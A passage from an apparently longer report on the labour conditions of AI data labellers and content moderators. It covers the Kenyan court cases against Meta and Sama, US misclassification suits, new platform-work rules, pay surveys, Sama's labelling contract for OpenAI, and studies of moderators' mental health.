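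Nderi was due to rule on both petitions on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decision without setting a new date. Wambalo, one of the petitioners, called the delay a "profound failure", according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). On 27 April allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama over labour rights violations. The summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) gives the result but not the court's orders or reasons, and does not mention an appeal.

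That result alone does not amount to a ruling that Meta employed the moderators. The petitions also alleged human trafficking, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity, and a court can hold a client responsible for some of those without finding that it was the employer. The court could also have found against both companies and ordered Sama to pay most of the compensation.

After April, thirty former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, compared with the one million each that Majorel's lawyer said the earlier moderators were claiming. In November the Oversight Lab, Mutemi's organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcers. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes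 the Lab's complaint that workers have to pursue the contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach.

A final ruling that Meta was the employer would give Sama's former staff a second, much richer company to claim from. It would also help other annotators, such as those who labelled the glasses footage, if they could show that Meta controlled their work to the same degree. Meta could no longer avoid redundancy costs by ending a contract with a supplier. It might respond by sending the work to another country, where the ruling would not help annotators.

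Kenyan unions won a smaller victory in June 2026, when a court held that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that the country's main union federation welcomed the ruling. A cleaner whom an agency sends to a factory could therefore get the same negotiated wage as the factory's own staff. An annotator in Sama's office gains less, because there are no Meta employees there whose agreement could be extended to her. She would need a union at Sama. More than 150 moderators for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI voted to form a union in May 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

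### Contractors who say they are employees

Sama's staff disputed which company employed them, but people who work through labour platforms and expert marketplaces usually have no employer on paper. Several have sued in the United States, alleging misclassification, which means treating someone who is legally an employee as a contractor.

Workers brought such claims in California against Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025. A suit in May 2025 made a similar claim against Surge AI, which recruits through a platform called DataAnnotation. The workers complained of low pay, unpaid time and missing overtime. Scale denied wrongdoing and said it complied with the law. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale under federal wage law in May 2025. Such platforms usually argue that people choose their own hours, can turn down tasks and may work for competitors.

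California makes that defence difficult. Its law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it does not control how the person does the work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade of the same kind. A data-labelling platform may be able to show that its labellers choose their hours, but it will struggle to show that labelling falls outside its usual business. The state uses an older, more flexible test for some licensed professionals, including lawyers and doctors, although writing rubrics for a chatbot may not count as practising law or medicine.

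Suppose a labeller spends eight hours on a platform that pays $20 an hour, but not for the three hours she spends reading instructions and waiting for tasks. As a contractor she earns $100. California's minimum wage in 2026 is $16.90 an hour, and an employer cannot use higher pay for some hours to make up for paying nothing for others. As an employee there she would be owed at least $100 plus three times $16.90, or $150.70.

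The platform might also respond by hiring fewer people, fixing their hours or closing its service in California. Someone who labels data for two hours after her children are asleep could lose work that suits her. That is a drawback of reclassification, but it doesn't affect whether the platform has followed the law.

A win for these workers would not change anything for a Sama annotator, because she already has an employer and American wage law does not cover work done in Kenya. Nor would a win make the AI company liable, unless the workers could show that it employed them jointly with the platform.

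### New rules for platform work

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions vote, adopted Convention 193 on 12 June 2026 to set standards for work in the platform economy. The draft that delegates had agreed on a year earlier covered both employees and self-employed people who work through digital platforms, whether they deliver meals or label pictures. Its subjects included pay, safety, social security, the use of automated systems to manage workers, and the closing of workers' accounts.

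An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and it normally comes into force twelve months after the second ratification. This convention therefore cannot bind any government before June 2027. Each ratifying government then has to apply it through its own law.

The Convention could matter a good deal to a freelance annotator in a country that ratifies it, because she would not first have to prove that she is an employee. For instance, a platform might have to explain why it had closed her account. It is less certain that the Convention would cover a Sama annotator, who works in an office for a salary. Whether an outsourcer that distributes clips through a client's software counts as a digital platform would depend on the Convention's definitions and each country's law.

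The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, goes further on employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law still decides which facts count as control. A contractor in Lyon whose marketplace sets her rate, checks each task and tracks her screen would have a strong case for employee status.

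The directive also limits management by software. Platforms must tell people about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and a person must decide whether to close an account. These protections also cover self-employed people, with some exceptions. Member states must ensure that people who work through an intermediary get the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. That could matter in data work, where one data company sometimes recruits through another, as Scale AI did when it asked Mercor for engineers.

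Even so, the presumption makes the platform the employer, and the AI company that buys the labels remains a customer. The presumption would have made little difference to the Telus moderators in Barcelona, who already had employment contracts. The directive also applies only to work done inside the European Union, so it would not protect someone in Nairobi who labels footage recorded by a pair of glasses in Stockholm.

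## Pay and conditions: what field studies have measured

Researchers have used surveys to try to find out what moderators generally earn, which a court can leave unanswered when it decides who employed a particular group of them. There is no register of data workers to sample from, so researchers find people through a union, an employer, a labour platform or social media. Each route reaches different workers, so the choice of route matters as much as how many people respond.

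### Two studies of Sama

In 2024 and 2025 the African Content Moderators Union, academics and a Swiss data-rights group surveyed people in the union's industry. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The union sent out the questionnaire through its own network, and five of its officers co-wrote the paper.

The survey received 81 replies, 67 from people who were out of work and 14 from people who still had jobs. Nearly all the respondents lived in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. All but three were content moderators, and only 21 had ever labelled data, so the survey covers moderation much better than annotation.

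Fifty-eight people answered the question about pay. Pidoux and colleagues say that 72% earned $500 a month or less, but this leaves out five people who earned under $100. With them included, the share is 81% (47 of 58). Nobody reported earning more than $1,000 a month. Average earnings in Kenya were about $590 a month.

Low pay was also the most common complaint, raised by 56 of 63 people. Fifty-two feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 objected to strict confidentiality agreements. Of 62 people, 38 said they worked more than eight hours a day, although only 27 of 61 had contracts for more than eight. Some may have counted their breaks, since a normal shift at Sama spanned nine hours.

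Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but people who left on good terms have less reason to be in touch with a union. Many answers are probably also some years old, because Sama stopped moderating content in 2023.

*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) describes a randomised trial that economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology carried out in partnership with Sama to study its labelling jobs. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, the trial ran from 2016 to 2020, so it ended before ChatGPT existed.

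Economists studied 1,115 people who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital work. Applicants had to be aged 18 to 35, with a high school certificate and good English. Sama recruited them from low-income areas. A lottery assigned 281 to a comparison group that was not offered the course. Another 286 were offered the course but told that Sama would not consider them for a job afterwards. The remaining 548 were offered the course and a referral to Sama, where they still had to pass an interview.

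Interviewers telephoned everyone about two and a half years later. The table gives the averages for the comparison group and the researchers' estimates for the other two groups.

| Group | Monthly earnings (shillings) | Hours worked a week | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 13,440 | 27.3 | 30% |
| Course only | 15,470 | 28.0 | 29% |
| Course and referral | 18,410 | 33.4 | 20% |

The referral group earned 37% more than the comparison group and worked 22% more hours. The differences were smaller for people who took only the course, and could easily be due to chance. Sixteen months after enrolling, they were doing slightly worse than the comparison group, perhaps because they were waiting for office jobs that did not come. The women in this group had not caught up by the end of the study.

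Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama. If the referral made no difference to those who didn't, the average gain for those who got a job was about twice the gain in the table. Women gained more than men, earning 60% more than women in the comparison group. Some of the overall gain came from the pandemic, when Sama's staff could work from home and other people lost income. The overall gain was about 27% among people interviewed before pandemic restrictions began.

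Random assignment avoids the weakness of the union's survey because the groups differed at the start only by chance. A later difference in earnings is therefore good evidence that the job caused it. However, the comparison is with what similar young people earned without Sama, and many of them had no work at all.

The two studies are therefore consistent. An entry-level job at Sama paid about $301 a month including benefits, which Atkin and colleagues put at roughly 2.5 times the formal minimum wage. Spread over 22 nine-hour shifts, that is about $1.52 an hour. It was a good job for a young person from a poor district of Nairobi, but it paid only about half of Kenya's average earnings. The section on exploitation covers whether that is unjust.

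### Egyptians on labour platforms

Outsourcing companies pay their staff a monthly salary, but people who work through platforms earn whatever the available tasks pay. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues surveyed platform workers by posting a questionnaire as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker in 2024. They received 639 complete responses. Three-quarters of the respondents were men, three-quarters were under 35, and 60% had a science or technical degree.

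Respondents in Egypt earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, about 40% of the country's minimum wage of about $147. Their earnings were this low mainly because they spent only about 12 hours a week on platforms. They averaged $1.22 an hour, more than the national average of $1.01, and would earn about $211 a month at that rate if they worked 40 hours a week.

Respondents could not necessarily have worked 40 hours, because that depends on clients posting enough tasks. Earnings also varied greatly between people and from month to month. Nearly half of those who gave a figure made less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4% made more than $300, and these high earners pull up the average.

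Workers also had trouble withdrawing their pay. One worker in a focus group described waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release a payment, and then until the start of the next month for it to reach a bank card. In the survey, 120 people said they had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to transfer their earnings.

Antonio Casilli and Paola Tubaro, who co-wrote the report, also co-founded the research group DiPLab, which had already surveyed platform workers in France, Brazil and nine European countries. The Egyptian study draws on the same methods, which helps with comparisons between countries, although each sample depends on the platforms through which the researchers recruit. Recruiting this way misses people who have given up on the platform, which is the opposite weakness to a union's survey. It also includes people whose work has little to do with generative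 AI. Some of the Egyptian respondents tested websites or were paid to like posts on social media.

### Raters in the United States

The Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed American data workers between April and July 2025. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, covers answers from 160 people and longer interviews with 15 of them. They advertised the survey on social media and through networks of workers. They said in the introduction to the questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support organisations trying to build workers' power, which may have put off people who were content or who disliked unions.

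The respondents worked for 28 firms, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize, and many rated answers or search results for Google. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

Independent contractors reported a median of $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees. The contractor figure comes from only 21 people, and contractors cover costs that employers pay for their staff.

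Many respondents liked the job, which let them work from home around illness or childcare. 34% said they had a disability. Pay for Google's search raters rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14 in 2023, after a campaign by the union.

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, supplied Google with raters for its Gemini model, some of them through staffing firms. Several people described working there in fear of layoffs. One recalled a manager warning raters to work faster because the firm had not yet secured the project. In September 2025 *Wired* reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products, in at least two rounds that August. Raters were campaigning for equal pay and job security, and some alleged retaliation. The survey closed in July, so it cannot show how the dismissals affected pay or hours.

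*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI commissioned from Oxford Economics, gives a more favourable account. It surveyed 914 Americans, all of whom worked on Outlier, a platform Scale AI owns. Of these, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the proportion in the American workforce. Income attracted them to the work, 94% said, and 91% said flexibility did.

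The executive summary contains no figure for pay. Combs (2025), writing in *The National*, cites media reports that Scale has settled lawsuits over underpayment and misclassification.

Even so, the two American surveys may both describe their respondents accurately. In the union's sample, 45% had no other job, while 94% of the Oxford Economics sample had other professional or academic activities. Someone who rates answers on top of a salary has less to fear from an empty task queue than someone who depends on the work to pay the rent.

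Oxford Economics also describes annotation as a route to better work, because half of its respondents hoped to move into technology jobs. The survey did not follow them to see whether they did. The Nairobi trial, which tracked its participants over time, found that a short course alone did not lead to lasting work in technology. However, people who had worked at Sama and left were still earning substantially more.

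### Counting the unpaid hours

Advertised rates usually cover only the time that a client or platform counts. Two-thirds of the American respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for this time. More than half had taken qualification tests without pay.

To find out what an hour of the job is really worth, a worker can include those hours:

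effective hourly pay = (paid hours × rate) ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A rater in Missouri with the median pay and hours earns $435 a week (29 hours × $15). If she also spends eight unpaid hours waiting for tasks, her effective pay over those 37 hours is $11.76 an hour, below Missouri's 2025 minimum wage of $13.75. Three unpaid hours a week would be enough to put her below the minimum, since $435 ÷ $13.75 is 31.6 hours.

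Tasks can also take longer than the time allotted. A Telus worker said that a video might take ten minutes to check when the worker was allotted, and paid for, only five. If that happened to our rater for two hours' worth of paid tasks each week, she would work another two hours unpaid, and her effective pay would fall to $11.15.

Waiting for tasks restricts some workers more than others. Someone at home may be able to cook or look after a child until a task appears. But 85% of respondents were expected to be on call when no tasks were available, which limits what else they can do. Whether the law counts that time as work depends on the state and the worker's status.

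The best-known measurement of this kind is *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018). It used records of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers who had installed a browser extension that logged their activity. It estimated median earnings of about $2 an hour and found that only 4% of the workers earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. A letter mentioned in UCLA Anderson Review put the site's median at $1.77.

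Logs are more reliable than memory for estimating hourly pay, but researchers still have to decide whether to count the gaps between tasks as working time. A worker may spend a ten-minute gap looking for tasks or taking a coffee break, and counting it lowers the estimate. Hara and colleagues' figures come from a single site before 2018, so they are not a reliable guide to what people earn from writing rubrics today.

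### Pay against local wages

The same pay can look generous or poor depending on the benchmark. The table compares the figures above with a local minimum or average wage. The American average is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for private-sector employees in mid-2025.

| Pay | Local yardstick | Pay as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sama entry-level staff, about 2020: $301 a month | Kenya's formal minimum, about $120 | 250% |
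| Commonest bracket in the union's Kenyan survey: $251 to $500 a month | Kenya's average, $590 | 43% to 85% |
| Egyptian platform workers: $58.76 a month | Egypt's minimum, $147 | 40% |
| The same workers: $1.22 an hour | Egypt's average, $1.01 | 121% |
| American data workers: $15 an hour | federal minimum, $7.25 | 207% |
| The same workers: $15 an hour | Missouri's minimum in 2025, $13.75 | 109% |
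| The same workers: $15 an hour | American average, about $36 | 42% |

A government may set a minimum wage far below what people need to live on, and high earners pull up the average wage. In Kenya and Egypt, neither figure is a good guide to what street sellers or people working without a contract earn. For many applicants to Sama, such work was the realistic alternative.

A living wage is an estimate of what a worker needs for a decent life in a particular place, including food, housing, transport and some savings. The Kenyan, Egyptian and American surveys do not compare pay with a living wage, though that would often be the most useful comparison, but they do offer indirect evidence. In the American survey, 86% worried at least sometimes about meeting their financial responsibilities, and 22% had at some time been homeless because they could not afford to move or find housing. One evaluator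 in Pennsylvania put her household's bills at $3,800 a month. A rater with median pay and hours earns about $1,885 a month before tax, roughly half that amount.

In Egypt, three-quarters of respondents said they depended on platforms to pay their bills. Many earned so little from the platforms that this is hard to explain, unless they meant that the income covered a last small shortfall in the household budget.

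### Accounts without a sample

Aapti Institute's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), written for the German development agency GIZ, draws on interviews and group consultations with workers, organisers, researchers and journalists. The discussions focused on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The report does not measure how common problems are.

Its pay figures come from earlier reporting. In one comparison, contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while Kenyans earned under $2 for similar work for the same company. The US rate was at least seven and a half times the Kenyan rate, before adjusting for differences in prices. Much of the detail on how firms monitor workers comes from interviews by the rights group Equidem.

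Participants in Aapti Institute's African consultation said that layers of subcontracting made it hard to know who was responsible for wages or complaints. Firms also did not tell annotators what their labels were for. According to the report, some Kenyan employers set contracts to expire just before workers qualified for regular benefits.

The union's survey gives some support to that last point. Of the 63 people surveyed, 15 had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of those had worked for Sama, as had 18 of the 20 people whose contracts had been renewed three times or more. Jobs could last much longer than a single contract, since Atkin and colleagues give the average stay in an entry-level post at Sama as 25 months. But short contracts gave the company regular opportunities to let people go without making them redundant.

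For the Data Workers' Inquiry, nineteen data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany investigated their own workplaces and published reports, films and comics. Alexis Chávez described how Mechanical Turk paid some workers in gift cards, which kept them dependent on Amazon. Mophat Okinyi wrote about Remotasks, Scale AI's labelling platform, which closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024.

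This kind of work is good at finding problems that an outsider would not think to ask about. A questionnaire about hourly pay would miss the fact that someone received it as shopping credit. But 19 accounts are not enough to calculate how many people had the same experience. Okinyi and three other Kenyan contributors to the Inquiry also helped write the union's survey, so agreement between the two projects is weaker confirmation than it looks.

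### How many people do this work, and where

Nobody knows how many data workers there are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the companies that build the largest models rely on tens of thousands of them, based on estimates of the size of labour contractors operating in the United States. Aapti Institute says AI systems rely on millions of people. The figures are far apart partly because the first covers only training for a few leading companies, while the second includes everyone who labels or moderates anything for an AI system.

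Oxford Economics estimates that annotation gave nearly 200,000 people in the United States a chance to earn money in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. It extrapolated from Scale AI's data to the whole market and adjusted for people who use several platforms. The estimate includes labelling for self-driving cars and medical imaging. When Scale AI announced the same study, it more cautiously cited "tens of thousands of people".

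Most of these 200,000 people cannot have worked full time. Oxford Economics puts the American market at between $2.7 billion and $5 billion, which is $13,500 to $25,000 per person before the companies take out their costs and profits. If the workers averaged about 12 hours a week, as the Egyptian respondents did, their combined hours would equal about 60,000 full-time jobs.

Worldwide totals for a single platform are also hard to interpret. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) says that Outlier has connected "hundreds of thousands of people" with work since 2023, and that they have earned a combined "hundreds of millions of dollars". That is an average of between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars each over about two years. Mercor's count of registered experts is a similar total, far above the number who work in a given week.

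The largest figure in circulation is the World Bank's estimate, in *Working Without Borders* (2023), of between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers. It covers data workers along with anyone else who finds paid tasks or projects online, including graphic designers, translators and programmers whose clients have nothing to do with AI. If 1% of the lower figure did data work, there would be about 1.5 million data workers, and if 5% of the higher figure did, there would be nearly 22 million. The estimate also leaves out many data workers, because staff at an outsourcer such as Sama are employees, not gig workers.

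Pidoux and colleagues mapped the employers. Union members named companies they knew, and the researchers collected office and headquarters locations from company websites. They identified 17 firms, ten of which currently operate in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Six of the 17 have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The firms work mostly for North American and European clients, though client information was available for only seven. Some serve African companies, such as Standard Bank.

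An office on the map is weak evidence that people label data in that country, because many of these firms also run call centres. The map is just as likely to miss places where people do this work, because some outsourcers describe moderation and annotation as "call centre services", and firms such as Toloka AI hire people remotely without any local office. Survey respondents also named Upwork and Remotasks, which are not on the map. The map shows how widely the industry could recruit, but the number of workers in each country remains unknown.

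### What the samples can support

The trial in Nairobi supports the causal claim that offering applicants a course and a job referral at Sama raised their earnings. It does not show whether the same is true for labellers at other firms, for Sama's moderators, who did a different job, or for people who take labelling jobs now, when simple labelling is in less demand than it was before 2020.

The surveys can show that certain conditions exist and roughly what they are like, but their percentages cannot be generalised to the whole industry. At least 47 people in African data work, mostly Kenyans, earned $500 a month or less, and at least 52 feared punishment for speaking up.

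These percentages could be far too high if frightened workers are more likely to respond. If 60% of a workforce fear reprisals, and they are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a union's questionnaire, there would be 180 respondents who are afraid for every 40 who are not, or 82%. Pidoux and colleagues found 83%. Their result could therefore come from a workforce in which nearly everyone is afraid or from one in which two in five are not. They describe their study as exploratory and do not claim that it is representative.

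A survey on a company's own platform can mislead in the other direction, because people the platform suspended, or who left over pay, are less likely to answer. A larger sample does not correct this. Surveying 914 people on Outlier gives a more precise picture of its remaining users than surveying 160 would, but no information about those who have gone.

Findings deserve more trust when samples with different biases agree. Both the union's American survey and the study that Scale commissioned found that people value flexible hours. Studies also found high levels of education among both Egyptian platform workers and American annotators. Irregular income is a main complaint in both groups, although researchers recruited the Egyptians on the platforms and a union recruited the Americans through social media. None of these studies gives a worldwide average wage, and none has a proper sample of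 the lawyers, doctors and programmers who work through expert marketplaces.

Companies already hold much of the missing information, since platforms record when each person logs in, how long each task takes and how much it pays. If Scale AI published the distribution of hourly earnings on Outlier, with waiting time and suspended accounts included, researchers could compare it with what workers report.

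## Content moderation and psychological harm

Some data workers spend their shifts reading or watching disturbing material, including descriptions of violence and child abuse. Chatbot developers need this work because filters require labelled examples of abuse to learn to recognise it. Most of the medical evidence on how such work affects people comes from social media moderators, who do a similar job.

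### How a safety filter learns

Pretraining text taken from the web contains a good deal of abuse, which a model trained on it can reproduce. Developers use feedback to train a chatbot to decline harmful requests. They also build a separate filter, a model that estimates how likely a passage is to belong to a forbidden category. They can run the filter on training text before pretraining, and later on users' requests and the chatbot's answers.

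*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built a system for detecting unwanted text. The researchers sorted this text into five categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and wrote labelling instructions. External annotators applied the instructions, and OpenAI's auditors checked samples of their work. When the two groups disagreed, the researchers discussed the passage and clarified the instructions.

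Only 0.04% of the user requests that the researchers sampled involved self-harm, so an annotator reading at random would go through about 2,500 requests to find one. The researchers therefore used the current version of the filter to help choose what annotators read next. They took some requests at random, some that the filter rated as likely violations, and some that it classified with the least confidence. Annotators labelled these, and the researchers retrained the filter and repeated the process.

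This method found up to 22 times as many unwanted passages in rare categories. It saves labour, but it makes the worst material a larger share of what annotators read. If the full gain applied to self-harm, about one in 114 passages they read would be in that category, instead of one in 2,500.

The filter also needs examples of harmless text that looks harmful. Suppose it catches 90% of requests about self-harm and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 400 in a million requests are about self-harm, the filter catches 360 of them but also flags 9,996 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 29 is correct. An early version of OpenAI's filter classified the words "black women" as hateful. The researchers reduced such mistakes by adding 69,000 constructed examples.

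Machine-written text replaced some of the collected material. Public datasets had few examples of self-harm, so the researchers used GPT-3 to write the first ones. But when they added many machine-written examples, each labelled according to what they had asked GPT-3 to write, the filter got worse.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

The best-documented case of this kind of labelling comes from *TIME* magazine. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four workers. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama assigned about three dozen people in Kenya to the work, in one team per subject. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a detector it built into ChatGPT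 and helped remove toxic text from training data.

Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 in the end. At the agreed rate of $12.50 an hour, that would cover 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts, enough to label about 93,000 passages at 70 a shift or 200,000 at 150. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent tens of thousands, which fits Sama's figure better unless two or three people labelled each passage.

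Workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but would not say which jobs paid the most. It said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Junior labellers earned a basic $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit, so nearly 30% of their regular pay depended on continuing the disturbing work.

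All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read about, and called the work "torture". They said counselling was unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty and that their exposure would be limited.

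The contracts ended after a separate project in February 2022, in which Sama collected a trial batch of 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI at a price of $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that it cancelled all its OpenAI projects when its East African team raised concerns. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse and had not opened the files, so it could not confirm what they contained.

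Four employees said managers gave them another reason, *TIME*'s 14 February article about Sama's Facebook moderators. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations fit the dates, and both may be true.

Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months early. Most of the workers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such content, the staff answered that they needed the work to provide for their families.

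### When social media moderation feeds a chatbot

Sama employed both Facebook moderators and the people who labelled text for ChatGPT, but sharing an employer does not make the moderators' work an input to ChatGPT. Their decisions would be an input only if a developer used them to train a filter for a chatbot or its training text.

OpenAI's experience suggests that developers cannot rely much on labels made for other purposes. Markov and colleagues report that filters trained on public datasets, often drawn from Wikipedia and Twitter, did badly on requests to OpenAI's models. The requests were longer than the public examples, and the datasets used different categories from OpenAI's. Public examples helped at the start but could make the filter worse once OpenAI had enough labels of its own.

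Generative AI therefore does not generally depend on continuing social media moderation, but the two have some weaker connections. According to Perrigo, OpenAI followed companies such as Facebook in training a detector on labelled examples of abuse. A developer that trains on posts from a social network benefits when moderators have already removed the worst of them. A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot could use the same labels for both.

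Evidence about moderators is still relevant to data workers, since both have to pay close attention to disturbing material. The comparison is imperfect because moderators often judge images and video within seconds, whereas Sama's labellers read text and had two to eight minutes for each passage.

### Interviews and medical reports

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the human rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Altiorem's summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, reports that 42 of them worked for firms serving Meta, 24 for firms serving ByteDance and 17 for firms serving OpenAI. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that 76 workers described 60 separate incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety and depression.

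IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025) quotes a moderator in Colombia who said he handled 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so either there were long gaps between cases or he was counting only the time it took to decide.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* records the companies' replies. Meta said it required its suppliers to provide round-the-clock, on-site support from trained practitioners. Remotasks pointed to an anonymous hotline and to improvements it had made. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence to support the claims. ByteDance did not reply.

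Interviews like these are useful for understanding how moderation could cause harm. For example, one worker in Ghana depended on bonuses for 72% of his income, so slowing down after a distressing video could have cost him much of his pay. But interviews can't establish how many moderators are ill or whether the job made them ill.

Doctors' examinations give firmer evidence of illness. In December 2024 lawyers for Sama's former Facebook moderators, whose case against Meta began in 2023, filed medical reports with the court in Nairobi. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. People with PTSD keep reliving a traumatic event and avoid reminders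 of it. The American diagnostic manual counts events seen on a screen toward a PTSD diagnosis only if the person saw them for work, as Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) explain in *I've Seen Enough*.

Of the moderators Kanyanya examined, 81%, or about 113 people, had severe or extremely severe PTSD, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* puts the number of claimants at 185, so 61% of them had PTSD this severe even if everyone Kanyanya did not examine was well. If all the claimants were among the 260 moderators due to lose their jobs in 2023, at least 43% of that workforce had it. That share is too high to be explained by the choice of whom to examine.

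The cause of the moderators' symptoms is harder to establish. Kanyanya concluded that the moderation work was the main cause, but he was giving evidence for one side in a lawsuit. He also examined the moderators about a year after they had stopped the work, when many had lost their income and their right to stay in Kenya. Some symptoms do suggest that the content was a cause. Four moderators developed an aversion to patterns of small holes after seeing images of decomposing bodies, which is hard to attribute to unemployment.

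### Surveys on standard scales

Researchers have also given moderators clinical questionnaires. One, CORE-10, has ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4, and a higher total means more distress. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, used it at an international company that moderates for the entertainment industry. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, used it with 134 moderators from 12 African countries.

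| Group | People | Average CORE-10 score |
|---|---|---|
| General population, as cited by Abdelkadir and colleagues | not given | 9.9 |
| Moderators at the international company | 160 | 10.7 |
| Current TikTok moderators in Africa | 44 | 17.2 |
| Former TikTok moderators in Africa | 34 | 21.1 |
| Former Meta moderators in Africa | 49 | 25.9 |

The African moderators were in much worse condition, but the groups differed in several ways. About 80% of the international company's moderators responded, so the sample probably represents them well. Only 29% of respondents saw distressing material every day. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' online groups, and 66% of their respondents saw such material several times a day. Their interviewees also blamed their condition on expired work permits, low pay, constant monitoring and confidentiality agreements that stopped them from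 talking to their families.

Former TikTok moderators scored worse than current ones. The harm may last or grow after people leave, or the people who leave may be those who were suffering most. Unemployment also seems to matter, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points better than those who had not.

Both surveys found more distress among people who saw disturbing material more often. At the international company, moderators who saw it daily scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This is consistent with the material causing harm. But the researchers asked people how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone already depressed may find more of it distressing.

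Gauthier and colleagues made the closest comparison with other jobs. They recruited 19 moderators near Seattle and 26 data labellers and technical support workers with similar incomes and education, and trained clinical interviewers assessed them all. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the other workers. The researchers describe this as eight times the risk. If one support worker had received the same diagnosis, the figure would have been about four times. The support workers were more likely to drink at hazardous levels.

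The interviews also suggest that questionnaires can greatly overstate rates of illness. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD on a questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The researchers gave the same questionnaire to 166 moderators, mostly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and 26% scored above the cut-off. If interviewers had confirmed one in five of those cases too, the PTSD rate would be about 5%, though a ratio based on five people is very rough.

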